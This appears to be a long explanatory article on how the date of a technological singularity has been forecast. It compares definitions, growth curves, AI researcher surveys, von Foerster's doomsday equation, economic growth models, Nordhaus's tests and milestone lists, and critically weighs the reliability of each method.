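# Forecasting the date of a technological singularity: growth trends, engineered AI, biology and nanotechnology

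## What a singularity is and how its date can be estimated

A technological singularity is a proposed point at which technological change becomes too fast or too strange for humans to follow, usually because greater-than-human intelligence drives it. Most writers expect that intelligence to be artificial, while some expect it to come from altered or computer-assisted human brains. A few expect a large role for molecular nanotechnology, proposed machinery that would build products by placing molecules with atomic precision.

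People have been estimating the date of a singularity since the 1960s, using very different methods. Some extend a curve of population, economic output or computing power until it reaches a critical point. Others estimate when engineers will build an AI that can do AI research, and how fast it would then improve itself. Still others ask how long it would take genetics or brain implants to produce minds beyond the human range. The answers range from "it has already begun" to 2050 and later, and much of that variation comes from different definitions of "singularity" rather than from the evidence.

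### Infinity, horizon, superhuman mind

In mathematics, a singularity can be a point where a quantity becomes infinite. In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, the computer scientist Hutter (2012) similarly defines a singularity as an infinite change of an observable quantity in finite time. He distinguishes it from an intelligence explosion, in which intelligence rises rapidly to far beyond the human level but need not become infinite. He thinks the laws of physics probably forbid a literally infinite change, but that today's computers are far enough from the physical limits to allow something close to it. In *An overview of models of technological singularity*, Sandberg (2009) lists nine meanings of the term and notes that few people, if any, find the infinite one plausible. He also complains that readers who take the word mathematically tend to dismiss the whole subject as unphysical.

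The oldest recorded use of the term is looser. In *John von Neumann*, a memorial essay for the mathematician, his friend Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation about technology's accelerating progress, which seemed to be leading to "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human life could not go on in its familiar form. The passage describes a point past which present experience is no guide. It gives no date or mechanism and does not mention thinking machines.

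Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, made that idea famous. In an early statement reproduced by Singularity Weblog, he compared the coming transition to "the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole". He complained, partly as a novelist, that a story set more than a century ahead needed a nuclear war in between to keep its world intelligible. In a later talk, Vinge (2005) explained his choice of term. In mathematics, a singularity can be a place where some regularity breaks down, even if nothing becomes infinite, and in physics the term suggests a place where the rules change.

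The remaining meaning of "singularity" is the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the statistician I. J. Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one, and so on. Good called the result an intelligence explosion, and thought the first such machine was more likely than not to appear before the end of the twentieth century. Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, connected the arrival of such machines to the idea of a horizon beyond which the future can't be predicted. He wrote that von Neumann seemed to have ordinary progress in mind, whereas for Vinge "the superhumanity is the essence of the Singularity". Without it, he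 argued, there would only be a glut of new technology that society never properly absorbed.

These three definitions give forecasters different things to date. If a singularity is the point where a formula goes to infinity, its date can be calculated from the formula to any precision. If it is the arrival of superhuman intelligence, people could test for it once they agreed on a test. If it is a prediction horizon, it depends on who is making the predictions.

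### Yudkowsky's three schools

AI risk theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky sorted the confused ideas about the singularity into three schools of thought in an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2007). Each school has a modest core claim and a much bolder strong claim.

| School | Core claim | Strong claim | Advocates he lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating Change | Technological change feeds on itself, so the recent past understates what is coming | Change follows smooth curves, usually exponential, so one can predict arrival dates with fair precision | Ray Kurzweil, John Smart, possibly Alvin Toffler |
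| Event Horizon | Technology will soon improve on human intelligence, and the future will then differ in kind | Only a mind at least as smart can predict a superhuman mind, so the future beyond it is unknowable | Vernor Vinge |
| Intelligence Explosion | Intelligence produces technology, so technology that raises intelligence closes a loop | Each improvement sets off more than one further improvement of similar size, as in a nuclear chain reaction, up to superintelligence | I. J. Good, Yudkowsky |

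The core claims support one another, but Yudkowsky argues that the strong claims tend to conflict. His example is a forecast for 2099 that extends Moore's law, the steady doubling of computing power, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. It conflicts with the Event Horizon because the forecaster is trying to outguess a superior mind. It also conflicts with the Intelligence Explosion, since progress should be faster once the researchers think at the speed of transistors instead of neurons.

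Only the strong claim of Accelerating Change yields a date by itself. The Intelligence Explosion view requires two estimates, one for when the self-improvement loop begins and one for how long it then takes to run. Earlier growth trends may be a poor guide to that duration. Someone who holds the Event Horizon view can try to date the horizon but cannot consistently date anything beyond it.

### Vinge's routes and his thirty-year window

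Vinge presented his 1993 essay at a symposium that NASA's Lewis Research Center sponsored. He listed four ways in which greater-than-human intelligence might come about:

- engineers build computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent;
- large computer networks, together with their users, "wake up" as a superhuman entity;
- the interface between a person and a computer becomes so close that the pair counts as superhuman;
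- biologists find ways to improve the natural human intellect.

The first three depend on better computer hardware, which had improved steadily for decades. Vinge concluded from that trend that superhuman intelligence would arrive within thirty years. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making such predictions for thirty years, so Vinge gave specific dates: "I'll be surprised if this event occurs before 2005 or after 2030."

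Vinge had a solid hardware trend to extrapolate, but the level it had to reach was uncertain. Participants at a 1992 workshop he described disagreed about how much computing the brain does. Most accepted the roboticist Hans Moravec's estimate that hardware would match the brain in ten to forty years. One minority thought the largest computers of the day were within a factor of a thousand of the brain. Another suspected that single neurons do far more than people assumed, which could leave the machines short by a factor of ten billion. The two minorities' estimates differ by a factor of ten million. At one doubling every eighteen months, the rate Hutter gives for Moore's law, closing that gap would take about 35 years, longer than Vinge's whole window. Vinge acknowledged that if the second minority was right, the Singularity might never come. Hardware progress would then level off in the early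 2000s because nobody could automate the design work needed to continue it.

The fourth route, biology, had no comparable trend, so it was not used to calculate the date. Vinge nonetheless thought that amplifying human intelligence was probably easier than building intelligence from nothing, because the hardest development problems were already solved in humans.

Seventeen years later, in *The Technological Singularity*, Vinge (2010) told an AI conference that he still considered the Singularity the most likely non-catastrophic outcome for the near future, and he kept the same schedule, which runs until the end of 2030. His list of routes had changed a little. It no longer had a separate entry for biology, and it now included AI, intelligence amplification, networks plus humanity, and "Digital Gaia", his name for sensors and processors so small and numerous that they pervade the environment.

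### Three curves that start out the same

Most attempts to estimate a date from a trend are based on one of three kinds of growth. In the formulas below, x is the quantity (people, dollars, computations per second), t is time in years, and x₀ is the value of x at the start.

**Exponential growth** has a constant percentage rate g:

x(t) = x₀ · e^(gt)

**Hyperbolic growth** has a percentage rate that rises with the size of the quantity. In its simplest form, with T as the year in which the formula reaches infinity:

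x(t) = x₀ · T / (T − t)

**Logistic growth** begins almost exponentially and then flattens out below a ceiling K, with k setting the pace:

x(t) = K / (1 + (K/x₀ − 1) · e^(−kt))

Suppose all three curves start at 1 and initially grow by 2% a year. The hyperbola approaches infinity at year 50, and the logistic curve has a ceiling of 10, which makes k about 2.2%.

| Year | Exponential | Hyperbolic | Logistic |
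|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 1.11 | 1.11 | 1.10 |
| 10 | 1.22 | 1.25 | 1.22 |
| 25 | 1.65 | 2.00 | 1.62 |
| 40 | 2.23 | 5.00 | 2.13 |
| 49 | 2.66 | 50.00 | 2.48 |
| 50 | 2.72 | infinite | 2.52 |
| 100 | 7.39 | no value | 5.06 |
| 200 | 54.60 | no value | 9.04 |

After ten years the three worlds differ by at most about 3%, which is less than the measurement error in most historical series. Yet one world's formula breaks down forty years later, another world grows without limit, and the third ends up at ten times its original size.

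The hyperbola reaches infinity at a finite date because each doubling takes half as long as the one before. The first takes 25 years, the next 12.5, the next 6.25, and the infinite series adds up to exactly 50 years. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Ord (2026) recounts a version that the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1985. If computers do the research that doubles their own speed, and the first doubling takes two years, then the second takes one year, the third takes six months, and the whole series takes four years.

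Every doubling of the exponential, by contrast, takes the same 35 years. The curve will eventually pass any level, so it gives a date only once someone chooses a threshold. *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement*, a 2020 paper, similarly argues that knowing machine intelligence grows exponentially gives almost no information about when, or whether, a singularity will occur. So when a forecaster gets a date from an exponential trend, as Kurzweil does with the price of computing, the choice of threshold deserves at least as much scrutiny as the trend.

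Growth faster than any exponential does not necessarily imply a date for a singularity either. Ord gives the example of a quantity x whose yearly increase is proportional to x times the logarithm of x. It grows as an exponential of an exponential but is still finite in every year. He also does not think anyone in the field expects a real quantity to reach infinity. A hyperbola can describe a process well for a while, but something the model leaves out must take over by the year in which the curve reaches infinity.

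Waiting for more data helps show which curve is right, but only up to a point. *Parameter estimation and uncertainty quantification using information geometry*, a 2021 paper on fitting such models, found that data from the early and middle part of logistic growth leave the ceiling extremely uncertain. *Sigmoids behaving badly* (2021) makes a stronger claim, using the spread of a new product as its example. Early sales figures come only from enthusiasts. If the cautious majority behaves differently, those figures contain no information about where the curve will bend, and fitting a logistic formula to them produces "spurious certainty".

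AI provides a current example of this. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, fitted an exponential to the time horizons of successive models. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes with a stated success rate, measured by how long a skilled human needs. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) fitted an S-curve to the same data, got a closer match, and projected a plateau in the near future. The paper acknowledges that the comparison is not rigorous, because the S-curve had more adjustable parameters. Later evidence counts against the plateau. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), a November forecast from the AI Futures Project, reports METR's estimate that the AI company Anthropic is now making progress at about twice its historical rate.

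### What a forecast date means

Forecasters who do not trust a single curve usually give probabilities, and journalists then quote the median in headlines. The median is the date by which the forecaster thinks the event has a 50% chance of having happened. Someone with a median of 2047 gives even odds that the event will come later, perhaps much later, though the median is easy to misread as the year they expect it. Someone who thinks the event will probably never happen has no median date.

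*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), the largest survey of AI researchers, questioned 2,778 of them in late 2023. For each milestone, a respondent gave three years, each with a probability that the milestone would be reached by then. The survey team fitted a smooth probability curve through each person's three points and averaged the curves. For machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, the averaged curve reached 10% in 2027 and 50% in 2047, assuming that science continues undisrupted.

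These dates depended heavily on how the question was asked. Half the respondents were given fixed probabilities and asked for years, and their answers put the 50% point 17 years away, compared with 34 years for the half who were given fixed years and asked for probabilities. When Grace and colleagues asked about the automation of all occupations rather than all tasks, the 50% date was 2116, which is 69 years later. A machine that can do every task can presumably do every job, so most of that gap looks like an effect of the question, though the survey team could not say for certain what caused it.

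Forecast dates can also differ widely because people use "singularity" for three different events. The first is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which matches humans across most cognitive tasks. The second is superintelligence, which is far better than the best humans at virtually all of them. The third is transformed growth, in which the whole economy speeds up; Hutter relays the economist Robin Hanson's suggestion that output might then double every month, or even every week. Two forecasters might both expect AGI in 2030, superintelligence in 2035 and, because factories and power plants take time to build, transformed growth in 2055. If asked for the date of the singularity, one could say 2030 and the other 2055, even though they disagree only about what the word means.

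Careful forecasters specify an event instead of using the word "singularity". Lifland and colleagues forecast that AI that a company would prefer to a team of the best human researchers working without AI will likely arrive in 2027, if nobody deliberately slows development. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

Public statements are seldom so careful. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told an International Monetary Fund audience in October 2026 that the singularity had begun that year. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 477*, quotes Vinge's 1993 wording, but he is dating the start of a process. His evidence is that AI has started to contribute at the frontier of science, and he expects the general speed-up in the coming years. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has used the word for both a present state and a future event within five months.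 In July he said, "We're now, like, in the singularity," according to ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026), which took him to mean that AI can improve itself. In December he placed humanity "on the eve of the singularity", according to *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near* (Sanders, 2026).

The singularity may also not fall on a single day. Vinge distinguished a hard takeoff, which might take less than 100 hours, from a soft takeoff, which takes years and whose start and end people could keep disputing.

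## Extrapolating population, output and historical milestones

The most direct way to date a singularity is to fit a hyperbola to a long historical record and find the year when the formula reaches infinity. Forecasters have done this with world population, economic output, and lists of major events such as the origin of life and the Industrial Revolution. The date given by the best-known population forecast, Friday, 13 November 2026, has now passed.

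### The doomsday equation

Models of animal populations usually assume that crowding slows growth, because more animals compete for the same food. That assumption produces the logistic curve. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, argued that humans may be an exception. People communicate, so they can form what the three called coalitions, and in the extreme case a whole population plays as a single team against nature. A larger team might be better at feeding and protecting its members, in which case the growth rate would rise with numbers:

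growth rate = a₀ · N^(1/k)

Here N is the population, and a₀ and k are constants to estimate from data. The yearly increase is the growth rate times N:

dN/dt = a₀ · N^(1 + 1/k)

The easiest way to see where this leads is to follow the quantity N^(−1/k), which shrinks as the population grows. Under the equation above it falls by the same amount, a₀/k, every year. Anything that falls steadily reaches zero on a definite date. Call that date t₀. When N^(−1/k) is zero, N is infinite, and rearranging gives

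N = K / (t₀ − t)^k

where K bundles the other constants together.

Von Foerster and his colleagues fitted the three constants by least squares to 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958. They got k = 0.990 ± 0.009, K = 1.79 × 10¹¹ ± 8% and t₀ = 2026.87 ± 5.50 years. The fitted curve typically differed from the estimates by about 7%, which is impressively close for a formula with three constants covering about two thousand years.

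The day comes from the decimal .87, which corresponds to about 318 days into 2026. Because the figure has only two decimals, any date from 12 to 16 November would fit. The 13th was a Friday and von Foerster's birthday. "It was a joke," the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, pointing to the error of five and a half years either way. That error puts the blow-up between mid-2021 and mid-2032.

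On a curve like this, each doubling takes about half the remaining time. Shendruk (2026) calculates in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026* that a population that doubled about every 30 years in 1960 would have doubled every five years by 2016 and every six months by the end of 2025.

Von Foerster and his colleagues also reported that, with the same formula and the evidence of their own day, Charlemagne could have predicted doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. These shrinking errors show that the curve had described the past well for a long time, but not that it would continue to hold after 1960.

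### When the formula stopped working

The table compares the formula's value for each listed year with the population figure in Infoplease's *Total Population of the World by Decade, 1950-2050*. The growth columns are calculated from the totals.

| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual (billions) | Formula: growth over next ten years | Actual growth over next ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.79 | 3.04 | 17% | 22% |
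| 1970 | 3.28 | 3.71 | 21% | 20% |
| 1980 | 3.97 | 4.45 | 27% | 19% |
| 1990 | 5.03 | 5.28 | 37% | 15% |
| 2000 | 6.89 | 6.08 | 59% | 14% |
| 2010 | 10.91 | 6.96 | 143% | 12% |
| 2020 | 26.56 | 7.79 | infinite | – |

The formula matched total population well for more than thirty years. In *Friday 13 November 2026 will be doomsday* (Mapping Ignorance, 2026), the historian Alan MacEachern writes that population began to fall behind the formula around 1993. Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, found population still ahead in 1994. The two accounts differ by little more than the uncertainty in the population counts.

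The growth columns show that the formula began to fail much earlier. The population grew faster than the formula required in the 1960s, slightly slower in the 1970s, and clearly slower in the 1980s. The extra growth of the 1960s hid the later shortfall until the 1990s, so the formula stayed accurate for so long partly because two errors cancelled out. According to Our World in Data, the world's population growth rate peaked at 2.2% a year in 1962 and 1963, two or three years after the paper appeared.

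The fitted curve also implies a date for any given growth rate, because the rate equals 0.99 divided by the number of years left before the population becomes infinite. The peak rate of 2.2% implies 45 years left, which puts the date at about 2008. The average rate of the 2010s, about 1.1%, implies 87 years left from the middle of that decade, which puts the date after 2100. Someone who repeated the calculation each decade would have seen the number of years left grow.

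The cause was a fall in birth rates. Cohen told Gibbs that von Foerster did not allow for people choosing to have fewer children. Mapping Ignorance puts the global birth rate at slightly under half its 1960 level, and an analysis covered in IFLScience's *Has The World Already Dropped Below Replacement Fertility Rate?* (2026) concludes that humanity is probably now having too few children to replace itself. DeGeurin's *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (2026) gives the actual population in autumn 2026 as about 8.3 billion.

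Cohen's criticism of the equation is fair, but it is a little hard on the paper. Von Foerster and colleagues made their forecast conditional on population growing as it had for two millennia, and they closed by proposing a "peoplo-stat", a control mechanism to hold the population steady. They calculated that it would have to roughly halve the birth rate, or cut the average family to slightly more than two children. That is close to what happened, though without a central mechanism. Rocha (2026), who discussed the paper with von Foerster, says in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's “doomsday” equation* that von Foerster wanted people to act on population growth before finite resources forced it to slow. Rocha also draws a wider lesson, that self-regulating systems adapt in ways that past data can't reveal.

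### More people, more ideas

*Population Growth and Technological Change*, by the economist Michael Kremer (1993), replaced the coalition argument, which was only a sketch, with a mechanism that other economists could test. Kremer assumed that each person has the same small chance of inventing something, and that everyone can use an invention without using it up. Under these assumptions, doubling the population doubles the percentage rate at which technology improves. Following Thomas Malthus, he also assumed that for most of history better technology did not make people richer for long. It let more of them survive, until income per person fell back to its earlier level.

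Under these assumptions, more people have more ideas, which make it possible to feed more people, so the population's percentage growth rate is proportional to its size. This is von Foerster's equation with k equal to 1. His fitted value of 0.990 differs from 1 by barely more than its margin of error.

Kremer checked the prediction against estimates of population going back a million years and found that growth rates tended to rise with population until recent decades. His other test is more interesting because it does not rely on the shape of one curve. At the end of the last ice age, rising seas separated the people of five regions: Eurasia with Africa, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania, and the small Flinders Island nearby. If more people have more ideas, the largest region should have advanced furthest by the time Europeans reconnected them around 1500. As the theory predicts, Eurasia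 and Africa had the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas with their cities and farming, and then Australia. Tasmania had even simpler tools than Australia, and the population of Flinders Island had died out.

The five regions are a small sample, and they also differed in climate and in the plants and animals available for farming. The test still matters, because a good fit to the population curve cannot identify the mechanism. Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto (2025), in *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution*, derive the same hyperbola from the number of possible pairs of people. Pairs increase roughly with the square of the population, so if births do too, the growth rate is again proportional to N. This is less plausible than Kremer's explanation, since a person in a world twice as populous does not have twice as many children.

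New ideas kept coming after the 1960s, but the loop in Kremer's mechanism broke because people above a certain income have fewer children as they get richer. The blogger Scott Alexander (2019) argues in *1960* that the resulting slowdown in population growth cancelled the singularity implied by von Foerster's equation. In his account, machines made up for some of the missing people, but the conversion of people into researchers had slowed. He adds that AI might restart the loop by converting money into researchers directly, an idea that also appears in hyperbolic models of AI software.

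### From population to output

If greater wealth no longer increases the population, economic output is the more natural series to extrapolate. Output per person can keep rising after birth rates fall, and societies can spend the extra on machines and research. Output also seems to have accelerated more sharply than population over the long run. Bellina and colleagues explain this by assuming that yearly growth in output is proportional to output times population, and by noting that output has historically tracked the square of the population. Yearly growth is then proportional to output to the power 1.5. This gives a steeper hyperbola, in which output rises with the inverse square of the time left before it becomes infinite.

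Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette (2001) analysed population and output together in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population, economic and financial indices*. Their method came from Sornette's work on how materials rupture and how financial bubbles burst. They fitted a hyperbola with oscillations that become more frequent as the critical date approaches. They applied it to about two thousand years of population and output estimates and to stock-market indices covering the previous two centuries. The series were compatible with a single critical time, 2052 ± 10 years.

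Johansen and Sornette knew that population growth had already slowed from a peak they put around 1970, some 80 years before their critical date. They argued that real systems round off a singularity instead of reaching it, and took the slowdown as a sign that the transition to a new regime had begun. They may be right, but this makes the forecast hard to refute, because both an explosion around 2052 and a levelling-off decades earlier would support it. Their date is also 25 years later than von Foerster's. One would expect a later date from adding four decades of data in which population growth peaked and then declined.

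**Growth modes.** In *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000), the economist Robin Hanson fitted two million years of world output with a series of exponentials, which never reach infinity, each faster than the one before. In his model, output doubled about every 224,000 years in the hunting economy and about every 909 years in the farming economy, and it doubles about every 6.3 years in the industrial economy once that mode fully dominates. Each mode multiplied output by a few hundred before the next took over.

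A series of exponentials like this can look much like a hyperbola, but it implies a different future. Growth stays at the industrial rate until something new arrives, and then jumps. Going from hunting to farming sped growth up by a factor of about 250, and going from farming to industry by about 140. After a third jump of similar size, the world economy would double every week or two. Hanson said that the pattern "weakly suggests" such a mode could appear within the next century. The evidence is weak because he had only two transitions to generalise from, and the earlier modes don't determine how long the current one should last.

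**Random growth.** David Roodman, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, tried to put proper error bars on the hyperbola. A least-squares fit treats history as a smooth curve plus measurement error. In reality a plague or a war lowers output, and growth continues from the lower level, so the shock affects everything afterwards. Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, built such shocks into the growth process. Without them, his equation is

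growth rate = s · Y^B + δ

where Y is world output, s and B are constants, and δ is a small correction for processes such as depreciation. If B is zero, growth is exponential. If B is above zero, output reaches infinity in finite time. Using estimates of world output from 10,000 BCE to 2019, Roodman put B at about 0.55, so that each doubling of the economy raises its growth rate by nearly half.

He then let the model run forward many times with different random shocks. Nearly every path eventually exploded, and the median date was 2047.

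This is a better way to express uncertainty, but the economy has recently grown much more slowly than the model implies. On a smooth path with B = 0.55 that reaches infinity in 2047, output would have been growing by about 6.5% a year in 2019, but it was actually growing by around 3%. Roodman noticed the same thing when he fitted the model to data up to a given date and checked where the next observation fell in the predicted range. Growth tended to be higher than predicted during the industrial takeoff and lower than predicted in recent decades. He did not treat 2047 as a literal forecast, but took the model's path to infinity as a sign that the world economy is less stable than steady growth makes it look. When he added natural resources that growth can use up, collapse became possible as well as explosion.

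### Nordhaus's tests

All of these dates depend on projecting a total far into the future. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), Nobel laureate economist William Nordhaus instead asked what an economy should look like if it is already heading toward a singularity. He divided the goods and inputs of an imagined economy into information, whose price keeps falling rapidly, and everything else.

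The effect of cheaper computing on economic growth depends on how easily computers can replace workers, buildings and vehicles. If they can replace them easily, firms use more and more computing as its price falls, its share of the economy approaches 100%, and the growth rate of the whole economy rises towards that of computing. If they can't, cheaper computing soon adds little to growth, because people spend a smaller share of their income on it and whatever is still scarce and slow to improve limits the economy's growth. This happened with farming, which became enormously more productive and shrank to a small part of rich economies.

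Nordhaus turned this into tests that economists could run on national accounts. If a singularity is approaching, spending should shift towards the goods whose prices fall fastest. Capital should take a growing share of national income, and information technology a growing share of capital. Growth in both productivity and wages should be speeding up.

In Nordhaus's mainly American data, two trends were consistent with an approaching singularity. Capital's share of income had been rising, and so had information technology's share of the capital stock. Most of his other tests failed. Productivity growth was not accelerating, and consumers were not shifting their spending towards the goods with the fastest-falling prices. Even the two favourable trends were so slow that extending them put the crossing point around the end of the century or later. He concluded that the singularity was not near.

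Nordhaus's method has an advantage over curve fitting because researchers can repeat it every year to see which way the indicators have moved. But his data describe computers that mostly helped people work. If AI begins to replace workers across many jobs, the degree of substitution he measured could change within a few years, and aggregate statistics would show the change late. His results are therefore good evidence that the economy as a whole was not slowly approaching a singularity in the decades he studied, but much weaker evidence about a sudden start.

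### Milestones that come closer together

Population and output figures go back only a limited time. Some writers have instead tried to measure change by listing the most important events in the history of the universe and looking at the time between them.

Theodore Modis, a physicist and forecaster, compiled the most widely used list in 2002. He grouped related events from thirteen sources into 28 milestones, which Modis (2024) reprints in *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity*. The first is the Big Bang, and the sixth is the Cambrian explosion of animal life. The last six are Rome's fall together with the invention of zero (about 560), the Renaissance (1461), the Industrial Revolution (1777), modern physics with electricity and the car (1900), nuclear energy with DNA and the transistor (1950), and the Internet with the human genome (1995). Each date is an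 average over the events grouped under that milestone, so some look slightly odd.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil used the same milestones in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). He plotted the time between each event and the next against how long ago the event happened, using logarithmic scales, where each step multiplies the value by ten, on both axes. The points fall close to a straight line, with shorter gaps nearer the present. Kurzweil treated this as supporting evidence of accelerating change, but he based his date of 2045 for the singularity on the price of computing.

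In *The Twenty-First-Century Singularity in the Big History Perspective* (2020), the historian Andrey Korotayev used the line to estimate a date for the singularity. He calculated the rate at which milestones arrive as one divided by the gap between them, then fitted a hyperbola to that rate. Bellina and colleagues give the results for two lists of milestones. The second list comes from the Russian physicist Alexander Panov, who had counted 20 turning points from the origin of life to modern history.

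Modis–Kurzweil list: rate = 2.054 / (2029 − t)

Panov list: rate = 1.886 / (2027 − t)

Inverting the first formula gives the wait for the next milestone as the time left until 2029 divided by 2.054, or slightly less than half of it. In 1777, 252 years were left, which gives a wait of 123 years and matches Modis's next milestone, in 1900. Because each wait takes up only about half of the remaining time, the formula implies infinitely many milestones before 2029.

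Korotayev did not expect that to happen. He read the date as an inflection point, after which the pace of change begins to slow. Other writers who have used such hyperbolas expect a transition to something new. Heylighen, in *Accelerating Socio-Technological Evolution*, puts the singularity of a hyperbolic model of innovation around 2040 and interprets it as the moment when people and the web become a "global brain". The formula can't be used to choose between a slowdown and a transition, because it has no values beyond the date in question.

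Modis reached the opposite conclusion from Kurzweil using the same 28 events. He defined a milestone's importance as the complexity it adds multiplied by the time until the next milestone. If all the milestones are equally important, the complexity each one adds is one divided by that time. He then fitted an exponential curve and a logistic curve to these values, using each milestone's number in the list instead of the calendar year as his measure of time.

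Each curve implies dates for the next milestone and later ones. The table lists Modis's forecasts alongside those derived from Korotayev's first formula, starting from 1995.

| Milestone | Hyperbola ending in 2029 | Modis's exponential fit | Modis's logistic fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29th | 2012 | 2009 | 2033 |
| 30th | 2020 | 2015 | 2078 |
| 31st | 2024 | 2018 | 2146 |
| 32nd | 2027 | 2020 | 2270 |
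| 33rd | 2028 | 2021 | 2515 |

Complexity roughly doubles with each milestone, so each gap between milestones is about half the one before. Calling this growth "exponential" is misleading because in calendar time it is hyperbolic, with the milestones converging around 2021 or 2022. The first two columns are therefore two versions of the same idea, with end dates several years apart.

Modis argues that events have contradicted the exponential fit. It predicted five milestones as big as the Internet, DNA or nuclear energy by 2021, and he saw none. According to the logistic fit, change was fastest around the 28th milestone and should now slow.

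His first point is strong, since it is hard to find five such breaks between 2009 and 2021. The logistic alternative has much weaker support. Modis reports that the two curves fit about equally well except at the most recent data point, the gap between 1950 and 1995. That gap lasted 45 years, only slightly less than the previous gap of 50, while the exponential pattern predicted about 25. The choice between runaway growth and a plateau that lasts for centuries therefore depends on one gap. The logistic fit also puts the halfway point of all growth in complexity almost exactly at the last event on the list, which leaves its ceiling very uncertain.

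Modis suggests that a cluster of advances in AI, robotics, nanotechnology and bioengineering might be the 29th milestone, in 2033. Someone who thinks, as Clark does, that AI has already begun to contribute at the frontier of science might prefer a date in the early or middle 2020s. That would be about 30 years after the 1995 milestone, between the 14 years that the exponential fit predicted and the 38 that the logistic fit predicted.

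### How much of the pattern comes from the list-maker

Critics can object that people choose milestones with hindsight. Modis tried to reduce the effect of individual taste by combining thirteen sources. In response to some objections, he reports that dropping the Big Bang and the first stars hardly changes the fitted curves. Dropping everything before humans also matters little, because the two curves only begin to separate after the fall of Rome.

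Those checks deal with the oldest events, but the newest raise a more serious doubt. All thirteen sources are written from a modern point of view. People know far more about the last two centuries than about any two centuries in the Bronze Age, and they find recent events more important because they still live with the consequences. The gaps between milestones also depend on how events are grouped. Modis counts electricity, radio, the car, the aeroplane and modern physics as a single milestone, but another historian could easily count them as three, which would create short gaps where he has a long one.

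This kind of bias can produce a hyperbola with no acceleration behind it. Suppose that a historian's attention thins out evenly with age, so that she lists events from 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 years ago and so on back to the beginning. The event of 16 years ago has a gap of 8 years after it, the event of 8 years ago has a gap of 4, and in general each gap is half of the time between the event and the historian. The rate of milestones is then exactly

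rate = 2 / (year of writing − t)

This has the same form as Korotayev's two fits, and its constant, 2, lies between his constants of 2.054 and 1.886. A historian working in 1500 with the same habits would have found a singularity in that year.

That does not prove that the real lists are artefacts. Modis compiled his list around 2000, and the fit gives 2029, so the date is not just the year of writing. The Cambrian explosion and the Industrial Revolution were real events, and by most measures technology has changed faster since 1800 than before. But the straight line on Kurzweil's plot would appear with or without acceleration, so it is weak evidence of acceleration.

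The precision of the dates is also illusory. A hyperbola spanning billions of years can fit very well and still not distinguish 2029 from 2129, because changing the end date by a century does not visibly move the Cambrian explosion on the plot. Only the last few milestones help determine the end date, and they imply different dates. Keeping the constant at 2.054 and calculating the end date from one gap at a time gives 2411 for the gap after the fall of Rome, and 2110, 2030, 2003 and 2042 for the next four.

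The choice of reference year can matter. Modis lists his dates as years before 2000. Bellina and colleagues reprint nearly the same numbers as years before 2020, which moves the Internet milestone from 1995 to 2015. A 20-year shift is negligible for the first mammals, but it is longer than the period between 2015 and the predicted singularity.

Dates from such fits have moved over time. Panov's original estimate, in *Scaling law of the biological evolution* (2005), was 2004, with an error of about 15 years, and Korotayev's later fit to Panov's list gives 2027. Bellina and colleagues mention a similar fit to output per person that put the singularity in 2005. Some people thought it had predicted the 2008 financial crisis, but Bellina and colleagues dismiss this as a coincidence. They consider a reliable date almost impossible to estimate because the answer depends so much on the last observation.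 They cite von Foerster's Charlemagne example in support, but they mistake Charlemagne's 300-year margin of error for how far ahead he would have placed doomsday.

They also make a more fundamental objection. Real populations and inventions come in whole numbers and at separate moments, and when one writes the same growth equations in steps instead of as a smooth flow, they never reach infinity. If next year's population is this year's plus some fraction of its square, the answer is finite however many years one calculates. This is correct, but it matters less than it might seem, because the stepwise version still reaches absurdly large numbers soon after the smooth version reaches infinity. Something has to limit the growth in either case. Neither version includes the resource limits or human choices that would do this, so neither can be used to predict when they will take effect.

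Extending a growth curve into the past is another way to see how far to trust it. When Von Foerster and colleagues did this for fun, they found that the human population would have been a single "Adam" about 200 billion years ago, well before the universe existed. They took this as a sign that the formula stops applying when there are too few people to communicate. In *Life Before Earth*, Sharov and Gordon (2013) found that the complexity of genomes had doubled about every 376 million years. Extending that trend back to a single base pair of DNA took them to 9.7 billion years ago, more than twice the age of the Earth. They accepted the extrapolation and proposed that life began somewhere else.

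Bellina and colleagues examined the number of patents granted in the United States, a series that at least avoids the problem of picking milestones in hindsight. Patents multiplied quickly until about 1860, and since then their number has grown exponentially, with no sign of hyperbolic growth. The number of distinct technology codes that the patent office uses to classify them grew linearly until about 1980. Patents are a poor measure of an invention's importance, and their number also depends on law and business habits. Still, on this measure American invention has grown at a roughly constant percentage rate for over a century, and such growth does not by itself imply a date for a singularity.

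## Extrapolating the price of computing

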